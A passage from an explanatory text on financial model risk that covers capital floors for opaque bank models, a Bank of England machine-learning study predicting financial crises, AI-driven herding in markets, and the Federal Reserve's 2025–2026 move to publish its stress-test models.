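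An automatic circuit breaker can do some of this stopping. It halts the model when a condition the bank chose in advance occurs, such as an input far outside the range of the training data. If JPMorgan had set a breaker to trip whenever a new model's VaR differed from the old one's by more than 25%, it would have tripped on the first day. But someone might have overridden it, since the office had just persuaded managers to raise a limit.

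A circuit breaker also needs a fallback. JPMorgan could return to its old model in May 2012 because staff still knew how to run it. A bank that replaces a simple model with a neural network and stops maintaining the simple one will have nothing to switch to. Keeping the old model running costs money, but it gives the bank a permanent benchmark for the new one.

The paper proposes tighter terms for models that set capital. Supervisors could allow them only for certain kinds of risk and loan, or apply a stricter output floor. This floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital below what the regulators' standard formulas require. Under Basel III, the international agreement on bank capital, the floor is 72.5% of the standard requirement once it is fully in force.

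Suppose the standard formulas would require a bank to hold €100 million in capital, but its own models produce a figure of €50 million. Under the Basel III floor of 72.5%, the bank must hold €72.5 million, and under a stricter floor of 85%, it would have to hold €85 million. The floor limits the damage from a faulty model even if nobody finds the fault, which is valuable when nobody can understand how the model works.

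The floor does not help if the standard formulas also give too low a figure. If the bank in this example really needs €120 million, both floors leave it short. The floor also applies equally to accurate and inaccurate models. If €50 million was the right figure, the stricter floor makes the bank hold €35 million more than it needs and gives it less reason to build an accurate model.

### Should an unexplained model set capital?

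Supervisors could refuse to let such models set capital. The Basel Committee, which writes the international standards for banks, took a similar view in 2001, when it warned that a bank's ratings of its borrowers inspire no confidence if they come from a black box that the bank's own staff do not understand. The argument for a ban is stronger in banking than in medicine. A hospital gains nothing from a model that misses sepsis, but a bank can profit for years from one that underestimates risk, and other people may bear part of the loss if the bank fails.

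Pérez-Cruz and colleagues object that a ban would discourage banks from developing better models for managing risk. A bank that has to maintain a simple model for its supervisor anyway may not pay for a second, more accurate one. This is a real drawback, though its size is unclear. The researchers give no estimate of how much better the complex models are, and they cite a Canadian report's finding that complex models do not always predict more accurately than readable ones.

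The proposed waiver also depends on supervisors judging that a model's lack of explainability is "limited". They cannot yet judge this well, because they would need some way to measure it, and the same paper acknowledges that there is no accepted measure of a correct or complete explanation. In practice, they would have to rely mainly on the model's performance.

A model's performance is easier to judge on some loans than on others. Suppose a model predicts that 2% of 100,000 credit-card customers will default in a year, when the true rate is 3%. The bank will see about 3,000 defaults instead of 2,000, and the error will be obvious. Now suppose a model gives each of 200 large companies a 0.1% chance of default, when the true chance is 0.3%. If the companies default independently, the bank will see no defaults in about 55% of years. The model could understate the risk by a factor of three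 for a long time before anybody had good evidence of it.

A waiver therefore seems reasonable for credit cards and similar loans, provided there is a strict floor and a simple model ready as a replacement. Even for these loans, several good years of results do not show how the model would perform in a recession, when many borrowers default at once. Large companies, banks and governments rarely default, so a supervisor has little besides the model's reasoning to judge it by, and a ban is the safer choice until explanation methods improve.

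A bank could still use an opaque model on those loans to check the readable model that sets its capital. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that the international body for insurance supervisors suggests this arrangement for insurers. If the opaque model rates a company as much riskier than the readable model does, an analyst has a reason to examine that company's accounts. The opaque model's mistakes then take up some of the analyst's time but do not reduce the bank's capital.

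## Explaining a model that predicts financial crises

A bank's validators check its models, but a crisis can spread through many banks at once. Central banks therefore look for early signs that a whole country's financial system is becoming fragile. In *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, a study that began at the Bank of England, Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2021) tested whether machine learning could spot these signs one or two years before a crisis. They also tried to explain the warnings, because a central bank has to justify its decisions in public.

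The researchers used yearly records from 17 rich countries between 1870 and 2016. They defined a crisis as bank runs, or heavy losses that ended in public rescues, bankruptcies or forced mergers. They left out both world wars, the later years of the Great Depression, and any year with missing data. They also left out each crisis year and the four years after it, because a recovering economy is neither healthy nor heading for a new crisis. That left 1,249 observations, each covering one country in one year. Of these, 95 came one or two years before one of 49 crises.

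The models received 12 facts about each country and year, such as inflation, share prices and public debt. Two kinds of fact turned out to matter most:

- Credit growth is the two-year change in loans to households and businesses, relative to the size of the economy.
- The slope of the yield curve is the long-term interest rate minus the short-term one. It is usually positive. When it falls below zero, economists call the curve inverted.

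Both appeared twice, once for the country itself and once as an average of the other countries.

### Accuracy against logistic regression

The researchers first split the observations at random into five parts, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth. They then ran a harder test in which they trained the models only on earlier years, as they would have to in real use.

| Model | AUC, random split | AUC, forecasts for 1946–2016 |
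|---|---|---|
| Extremely randomised trees | 0.870 | 0.813 |
| Random forest | 0.855 | 0.792 |
| Support vector machine | 0.832 | 0.808 |
| Neural network | 0.829 | 0.833 |
| Logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.789 |
| Single decision tree | 0.759 | 0.788 |

Extremely randomised trees, the model that performed best in the first test, averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees built partly at random, so that many of their errors cancel out. When the researchers set each model to catch 80% of the pre-crisis years, the trees raised a false alarm in 18% of the other years and logistic regression in 31%. In this dataset, that means about 208 false alarms instead of 358, alongside 76 correct ones for each model. Roughly one in four of the trees' alarms was correct, compared with one in six for logistic regression.

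The opaque models had much less of an advantage in the forecasting test. The neural network scored highest, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant. For 2004 to 2016, which includes the global financial crisis, the trees scored 0.870 and logistic regression 0.867.

The random split may also have let models recognise the year. The two international averages are nearly the same for every country in a given year, so a flexible model could learn from Sweden and Spain that 2006 came before a crisis, then recognise 2006 when tested on France. In one check, the researchers prevented this by keeping all the countries from each year together, and the trees' AUC was only 0.765. The drop suggests that some of the headline score came from recognising the year, although the researchers report that their results are stable across four ways of splitting the data.

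Bluwstein and colleagues cite other research in which logistic regression consistently beat machine learning on quarterly data from 1970 onward. The case for an opaque model is therefore weaker here than for the ventilator network.

### What drove the warnings

The researchers explained the trees using Shapley values, the method behind SHAP, which divided each predicted crisis probability among the 12 inputs. They averaged the size of each input's contribution over all observations. The international slope accounted for 23% of the total, international credit growth for 18%, and the domestic slope and domestic credit for 11% each. No other input exceeded 7%.

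The same four inputs were also the most important in the other models the researchers explained, including logistic regression. This is reassuring because a logistic regression with 12 weights can't easily memorise particular years.

Plotting the contributions showed that international credit growth made almost no difference to the predicted risk below about 3% a year, but above that the risk rose sharply. Logistic regression cannot fit this bend unless someone adds a nonlinear term by hand.

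The explanations also differed between countries. Before the 2007–08 crisis, the warnings for the United States and Sweden came mainly from international credit growth. In Spain, which had a housing bubble, domestic credit also contributed strongly. But international credit growth was the dominant input only before that crisis, so its high rank depends heavily on a single episode.

Ordinary Shapley values do not show interactions, so the researchers also used an extended version that measures them separately. For two inputs, it averages this quantity over different sets of the other inputs:

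interaction = effect of both together − effect of the first alone − effect of the second alone

The strongest interaction was between domestic credit growth and the slope of yield curves abroad. Fast credit growth raised the predicted risk more when those curves were flat or inverted, and most of the crises in the data happened under those conditions. A separate analysis found that a flat domestic yield curve was more worrying when interest rates were low.

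### Testing the attributions

A Shapley value shows how much a model relied on an input, but not whether relying on it helped. To find out, Bluwstein and colleagues ran a second logistic regression, called a Shapley regression, which predicts the actual crises from the contributions:

log-odds of a crisis = constant + b₁ × (contribution of input 1) + b₂ × (contribution of input 2) + …

If the model uses an input well, the input's contribution should be higher before real crises, and its b should be clearly above zero. The table shows six of the 12 inputs. The debt service ratio is a rough measure of interest payments relative to the size of the economy.

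| Input | Share of contributions | b | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| International slope | 23% | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| International credit growth | 18% | 0.33 | below 0.001 |
| Domestic slope | 11% | 0.37 | 0.001 |
| Domestic credit growth | 11% | 0.34 | below 0.001 |
| Debt service ratio | 5% | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| Investment | 4% | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The last two rows show why the test is useful. The model relied slightly more on the debt service ratio than on investment, but only investment's contributions lined up with real crises, so the ranking alone would have been misleading. The main interaction also passed the test (p = 0.001).

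The p-values are probably too low, though, because the regression treats each country and year as separate evidence. The crisis of 2007–08 struck many countries for related reasons and may count for little more than one event. The test also cannot rule out the shortcut, because the contributions of the international inputs would also correlate with crises if recognising the year helped the model predict them.

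### What a central bank could do with the explanation

A central bank can do little with a predicted probability alone, especially since the trees give a warning whenever that probability passes 9.6%. If the bank also knows which factors led to the warning, it can compare them with economic theory. Fast credit growth often means that lenders are taking too much risk. A flat yield curve can reduce the profits of banks, which borrow for short periods and lend for long ones. It can also push investors into riskier assets, because safe long-term bonds pay little more than short-term ones. Bluwstein and colleagues think the link with low interest rates points towards this second explanation.

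The explanation can also help policymakers choose a remedy. If the warning comes from domestic credit, the central bank might raise the countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks build up in good times and can draw on in bad ones. If the warning comes from credit growth abroad, restraining domestic lending may do little, and examining the banks' foreign assets would make more sense. Germany and Switzerland had crises in 2007–08 because their banks were exposed to risks abroad, even though domestic credit had been shrinking relative to the economy.

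But a variable's attribution does not show that the variable causes crises. A central bank could steepen the yield curve by selling long-term bonds, and the model's predicted risk would fall. The sale would also lower the price of those bonds, which would weaken the banks that hold them. Bluwstein and colleagues state that their analysis does not necessarily identify causes, only conditions that leave a country more vulnerable.

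Comparing a warning with theory is also an easier test to pass than it sounds, because economists can usually find a plausible explanation afterwards. The model completely missed six of the 49 crises, and the researchers explain each miss. For example, they attribute Britain's 1890 crisis to lending to Argentina, which the data did not capture. That explanation is probably right, but it would not have helped anyone predict the crisis.

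If a central bank acted on a warning and prevented a crisis, the warning would look like a false alarm in the data. A model retrained on that data would underestimate the danger of credit booms, just as the pneumonia model underestimated the danger of asthma.

There is no sign that any supervisor has acted on this model. Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues (2020) first published the work in a Bank of England series for research in progress, and neither that version nor the later one reports a decision based on it. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) lists the bank's own uses of AI, such as summarising documents, writing code and analysing regulatory data, but does not mention a crisis-prediction model.

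Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, doubt that machine learning suits this kind of work, because crises are rare, each one is different, and the authorities' objectives are unclear and change. They still expect it to spread through the authorities "by stealth", since it is cheap and performs well on other tasks. A model could then influence a decision without anyone announcing its use.

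### Explained models that sell together

The crisis study uses AI to predict danger, but AI could also add to it. Danielsson, Macrae and Uthemann argue in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* that AI can destabilise the financial system even as it helps individual risk managers. One of their reasons is procyclicality, the tendency to buy when prices rise and sell when they fall, which makes both movements larger. This matters most if many firms use similar models, because the firms may then all sell at once.

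Explaining each model does not remove the danger. Suppose four funds own the same bond, and bad news lowers its price from 100 to 98. The funds use different models, but all four treat a falling price as a sign of risk. Each fund sells, and each sale lowers the price by another 2.

| Fund | Sells once the price has fallen by | Price when it sells | Price afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 98 | 96 |
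| B | 4% | 96 | 94 |
| C | 6% | 94 | 92 |
| D | 8% | 92 | 90 |

The news justified a fall of 2, but the price fell by 10. Every fund could truthfully explain its sale by saying that the price had dropped past its limit. A validator at any of the funds would see a cautious rule for limiting losses. The fault lies in how the four models affect each other, so nobody could find it by studying one model. If fund B had bought at 96 instead of selling, the price might have gone back to 98, and C and D would have kept their bonds.

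The funds may not change their behaviour even if they understand all this. Once fund D expects the others to sell, its best choice is to sell before them. Economists call this a strategic complementarity: an action becomes more worthwhile as more people take it. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, conclude that AI could calm the system or make it riskier, depending on such responses, the severity of the shock and the AI's objectives. They expect future crises to be more intense because AI reacts so quickly.

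Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, put the problem into a formula:

systemic risk = (share of firms using AI × correlation of their signals × strength of feedback) ÷ price impact

Feedback here means that the models' predictions change the market they predict. If the other terms stay fixed, halving the correlation halves the risk. The formula has no term for whether anyone can explain the models.

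### How the authorities plan to watch for herding

In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the whole financial system, warned about many firms relying on similar models. Many lenders might build theirs on the same open-source components or data, so one hidden error could lead all of them to misjudge the same risk. The committee compares this with the years before 2008, when lenders collectively underpriced risk. Trading models might also take similar positions and then sell at the same time when markets are under stress. However, the committee thinks models could also improve risk management, which could leave fewer firms needing to sell in a hurry.

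For its monitoring, the committee uses a regular survey of firms, conversations with traders and supervisors, and market data. It may later add reports of AI incidents and exercises involving many firms at once. There is still time to prepare, because in the 2024 survey firms described only 2% of their AI uses as fully autonomous.

Other countries are at a similarly early stage. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities internationally, received survey responses from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Few of them collected data on whether AI was making markets move together, according to the Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025). Fewer than half gathered any monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. They also had no shared definition of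 AI. Some asked firms to rank herding against other risks, but each firm can know only its own models and must largely guess about other firms' models.

In June 2026 the board proposed 12 sound practices for financial institutions, including explainability, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026). The final version followed that October, according to a Bank of Japan notice. The practices should help each firm manage its own models, but all four funds in the example could explain their models well and still sell at the same time.

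Simulations address the problem more directly. Members of Parliament had accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI. The bank rejected the charge in a letter, saying it was running scenarios and simulations focused on herding that could deepen a sell-off (Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026)). In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the deputy governor responsible for financial stability, adds that the bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to experiment with simulation methods and learn which features of an AI agent's design lead to herding.

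The Bank of England has also run exercises with real firms over several rounds, in which each firm learns what the others did and responds. An exercise like that would show how the four funds react to one another, because fund B would have to say in the second round what it does after fund A sells. The results are reliable only if firms answer honestly and their models behave in a real panic as they did in the exercise. Simulated agents, similarly, may not resemble the models that firms keep secret.

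Explanations might still help if a supervisor collected them from many firms and compared them. The falling price would rank near the top of all four funds' feature scores, so the supervisor could see a pattern that no single fund can. The Bank of England's published list of information sources does not mention such explanations.

Breeden also raises the possibility of market-wide kill switches, which would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a collapse. These switches would work without anyone having to explain the models, but they would also block people who need to sell for ordinary reasons, and traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it comes.

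## The Federal Reserve's stress tests: can publishing a model weaken it?

Banks could exploit the Federal Reserve's explanations of its models, just as fraudsters could exploit a card company's. In its annual stress test, the Fed uses models to estimate how much the largest American banks would lose in a severe recession, and it bases each bank's capital requirement partly on the results. It kept many details of these models secret, partly because a bank that knew them could prepare for the test instead of for a recession. It published the details in October 2025, and in September 2026 it adopted rules that let the public comment on the test every year.

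The models are sets of formulas and coefficients, some estimated by ordinary regression. They were opaque only to people the Fed did not allow to read them. The published formulas are the models themselves, so nobody doubts that this explanation is faithful, but people disagree about whether publishing the formulas does more harm than good.

### How the test sets a bank's capital

Michael Barr, now a Fed governor, worked at the Treasury in 2009, when the first American stress test was run. In *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), he recalls it as an improvised attempt to restore confidence in the banks. After the crisis, Congress required regular stress tests.

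The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) explains how the stress tests work. The Fed invents a recession and describes it with 28 variables, such as unemployment, house prices and interest rates. Twenty-one component models combine this scenario with data from each bank to project its income, losses and capital over nine quarters. The models assume that the bank's balance sheet stays the same, so a bank cannot pass by planning to stop lending. Banks with large trading businesses also face a hypothetical shock to market prices.

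Since 2020 the result has set a requirement called the stress capital buffer:

buffer = starting capital ratio − lowest projected capital ratio + four quarters of planned dividends

A capital ratio is a bank's capital as a share of its assets, with riskier assets counted more heavily. The formula expresses dividends as a share of the same total. Suppose a bank's ratio starts at 12% and falls to 9% in the scenario, and the bank plans dividends worth 0.5%. It must hold a buffer of 3.5% on top of its minimum requirement. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, that is $35 billion. If the models understate its losses by one percentage point of those assets, the buffer is $10 billion too small.

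### From partial secrecy to publication

Until 2018 the Fed gave only a broad description of its models, according to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020). In 2019 it began to release more about certain equations and key variables, along with the losses its models projected for hypothetical loan portfolios. A bank could learn something from these examples but not calculate its own result exactly.

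In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would publish the models and ask for comments. That same month, industry groups representing JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and other banks sued the Fed, demanding more transparency and a say in the rules, according to 鲍's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

The Fed released the full proposal on October 24, 2025. A staff memo, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025), lists what the Fed would publish: the models' equations, variables, coefficients and known limitations, the reasons for each choice, and the alternatives. The Fed would also ask for comments on each year's scenario and on any material change to a model. The memo defines a change as material if it could move one bank's projected capital ratio by 0.2 percentage points or the average bank's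 by 0.1.

Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the reform. In her *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025), she argues that secrecy denied banks due process and left them unsure how much capital they would need. She regrets that the Board acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable". Waller (2025), in a statement of the same title, expects public feedback to improve the models.

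*Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) gives ten reasons for opposing the package. Several concern gaming and outdated models, and one concerns the new models themselves. Barr calculates that the revised models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised banks' projected capital by about $115 billion in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected a revised revenue model to offset most of this increase, but Barr doubts the offset will last because that model relies partly on banks' own estimates, which they have a reason to inflate.

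In February 2026 the Board decided to leave banks' buffers unchanged until 2027 so that it could first build public feedback into the models, Retail Banker International reports. Barr (2026) dissented in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, calling the freeze an example of the stagnation he had predicted. But the freeze may not have lowered capital. In the June 2026 test, the banks' total capital fell by the least since 2020 (Campbell, 2026, *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake*), so updating the buffers might have reduced them.

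Campbell (2026) reports in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* that the Board adopted the final rules on September 30, 2026, by six votes to one. The rules closely follow the 2025 proposals. According to 鲍, the Fed will also average each bank's last two results when it sets the buffer, starting in 2028. The Fed expects the changes to halve the yearly swings in capital requirements without materially changing their overall level. Barr voted against the rules and warned that the reform would significantly weaken the test.

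### The theory of model secrecy

In *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, Leitner and Williams (2023) study when a regulator should keep such a model secret. They show that banks game a revealed model by investing where it is lenient, but that under secrecy they may avoid investments that would benefit society because they fear failing the test.

The regulator can fix this underinvestment by making the test easier. Even then, some disclosure can be the better policy, for example if capital shortfalls do little damage or if banks have a large appetite for risk. Under secrecy, a risk-loving bank may buy a risky asset and hope to pass. If it knows that the model treats the asset harshly, it has a reason not to buy it.

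Leitner and Williams (2018) found in an early draft that secrecy is also the wrong choice when the regulator is unsure enough about the banks' characteristics. Such a regulator cannot easily set a pass mark that suits the banks.

### An example with two kinds of loan

An invented example shows how publishing the model can raise or lower risk. A bank has $100 billion to lend to businesses or property developers, and both kinds of loan pay the same interest. In a severe recession, the business loans would lose 4% and the property loans 10%. The Fed's model is right about the business loans but projects a loss of only 2% on the property loans.

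The bank must hold capital equal to the projected loss. Capital is costly, so the bank prefers the loan that requires less of it. If the model is secret, the bank cannot tell which loan that is, so it splits its lending evenly.

| Model | Business loans | Property loans | Projected loss | True loss | Loss not covered by capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret, with the error | $50bn | $50bn | $3bn | $7bn | $4bn |
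| Published, with the error | $0 | $100bn | $2bn | $10bn | $8bn |
| Published, error corrected | $100bn | $0 | $4bn | $4bn | $0 |

Publishing the faulty model makes the bank riskier and reduces its capital. If the published model were accurate, the bank would see that property loans need more capital and would avoid them, which would make it safer.

If the Fed publishes the faulty model, the outcome depends on how quickly somebody gets it corrected. Let s be the share of the time for which the error remains:

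average true loss = 10s + 4(1 − s) = 4 + 6s

This is less than the $7 billion loss under secrecy if s is below one half. Over a ten-year period in which a recession is equally likely each year, publication therefore lowers the expected loss if the Fed corrects the error within five years.

The Fed might also find the error itself. If it did and kept the model secret, the bank would still split its lending evenly and could lose $7 billion, but it would have to hold $7 billion in capital to cover the loss. Publication is therefore most valuable for errors that the Fed would otherwise miss.

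The table leaves out the underinvestment that Leitner and Williams describe. Suppose the bank fears that the secret model projects a 12% loss on business loans, so it puts $30 billion into government bonds instead of lending it to businesses. The bank is safer, but sound businesses go without the credit. If the Fed published the model, the bank would lend to them. The bank would take on more risk, but the extra lending might well be worth it.

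### Many banks copying one model

The damage could be greater if many banks respond to the same error in the model. Publishing the model would let them all see which loans have capital requirements that are too low, and they could crowd into those loans. This is less likely while the model is secret, because banks guess differently about how it works. Private trading models carry a similar risk of herding, but here the banks would be following their supervisor's model.

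The Federal Reserve acknowledges that publishing its stress-test models could create a "model monoculture", in which banks rely less on their own models or make them more like the Fed's. A bank would then lose a useful check. JPMorgan's old risk model could serve as a check on its new one because it did not contain the same mistake.

Barr adds that banks may make their balance sheets look safer around the date of the test, a practice called window dressing. They may also buy hedges, investments that offset losses in the Fed's scenario, even if they could not realistically maintain them in a crisis. Barr also expects banks to hold less capital above the required level because they will be more certain of their test results.

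The Board's estimates do not measure the size of these effects. Barr points out that the Board accepts in its proposal that gaming will increase but does not estimate how much this would lower capital. Without that estimate, the Board's conclusion that the benefits justify the costs is a judgement.

### Whether outsiders will find the errors

Supporters of publication reply that secrecy also hides the Fed's mistakes. Kupiec argues in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that little is known about the accuracy of supervisors' models because outsiders cannot check them. Using data from the 2008 crisis, Kupiec concludes that inaccurate secret models could lead banks to put their resources in the wrong places. An error that makes a safe loan look dangerous can also discourage useful lending.

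Publication lets academics, analysts and banks look for such errors. The Fed also has to answer substantive comments before it makes a material change. Investors can use the models to judge how risky a bank is, and a bank that looks risky may have to pay more to borrow.

But the people best placed to recognise a fault often work for the banks. They have good reason to report a fault that makes their bank hold too much capital, but they gain by keeping quiet about one that lets it hold too little. Barr therefore predicts a "one-way ratchet", in which comments gradually push requirements down. The Fed's own example of useful feedback is an appeal for a lower requirement that Goldman Sachs won in 2024. That appeal may have been justified, but a bank is unlikely to appeal for a higher requirement.

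Academics and campaign groups can point out where the models understate risk, but they have less money for this work than banks do and cannot see all the loan data that banks send to the Fed. Publication would be safer if the Fed paid some of them to look for these errors.

### The published test that failed

The United States had tied capital to a published stress test once before. The Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) used the test to set capital requirements for the two companies it regulated, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans from lenders and guarantee them for investors. The government had to take control of both companies in September 2008.

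In *Supervisory Stress Tests, Model Risk, and Model Disclosure*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2013) describe OFHEO's test as "fully disclosed" and say that it "failed spectacularly". A later version, *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, examines how the test handled 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, a key part of the model. It identifies two main problems: OFHEO never updated the model or its parameters while the rule was in force, and the fall in house prices that the test assumed was not severe enough.

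This is weak evidence that publication leads to gaming, because both faults would have weakened a secret test too. It is better evidence against relying on publication to correct errors, since outsiders could read the model for years and OFHEO still left it unchanged.

The case also partly supports Barr's worry about outdated models. The Fed has so far revised its models every year, and the new rules still allow it to make small changes without asking for comments first. But large changes will take longer, and the Fed would need to make them if banks developed a new kind of risky product. In its proposal, the Fed also asked whether it should write the models into its regulations, which could make them even harder to update.

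Another difference is that OFHEO tested two companies in a single business, while the Fed tested 32 banks in 2026. A bank with many businesses has more ways to move money into assets whose risk the model underestimates. But an error about mortgages would probably do less damage to a bank that also lends to companies and credit-card holders.

### Ways to disclose less

A regulator can also choose something between full secrecy and full publication.

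| Measure | Can outsiders find errors? | Can banks exploit them? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the model after each test | Yes | Yes, if the next test uses the same model |
| Publish the model but vary the scenario | Yes | Less easily, if the losses depend on the scenario |
| Reveal only a range for each loss rate | Large errors only | Less easily |
| Let only independent reviewers see the model | The reviewers can | No more than under secrecy |

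The Fed already uses timing to protect its scenarios. Under the proposal, it tests the balance sheets that banks had on September 30 and publishes the draft scenario around October 15, when it is too late for banks to change them. The test date used to be December 31, so the data are now three months older. Timing protects models less well than scenarios, because the Fed writes a new scenario each year, but a bank can use this year's model to prepare for next year's test.

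Publishing the test results can cause a separate problem by stopping banks from sharing risks, as *Stress tests and information disclosure* (Goldstein and Leitner, 2018) shows. Banks that do not know which of them will suffer losses may agree to help each other, but once everyone knows which ones are weak, the strong ones have less reason to agree. In other cases, banks will share risks only if the regulator discloses some information.

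Varying the scenario helps if a bank has prepared for one particular kind of recession, but it does not help in the two-loan example if the model understates property losses in every recession. Under the new rules, the Fed has published more guidance on how it chooses its variables, which makes the scenario easier to predict. But large trading banks will also face two market shocks, and the Fed will count whichever causes the larger loss, so a hedge against only one will be less useful.

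Leitner and Williams find that a cutoff rule is sometimes the best form of disclosure. In the example, the Fed could reveal only that the model projects a loss below 5% on each kind of loan. The bank would no longer fear a 12% loss on business loans, so it could lend to sound businesses. But it still couldn't tell which kind needed less capital, so it would have no new reason to favour property loans. An outside expert who expected property loans to lose 10% could also tell that the model was wrong.

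Independent reviewers could look for errors without showing the model to the banks. They would have to meet the same standard of effective challenge as a bank's own reviewers. They should also be free to publish their conclusions, because a regulator could otherwise ignore an embarrassing report. This would not satisfy Bowman, who thinks banks are entitled to see the rules that determine their capital.

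Barr would prefer to separate capital requirements from the test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed’s Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Banks would then have much less to gain from gaming the model. But the test would protect the financial system only if supervisors acted on what they found, and the JPMorgan case suggests they may not.
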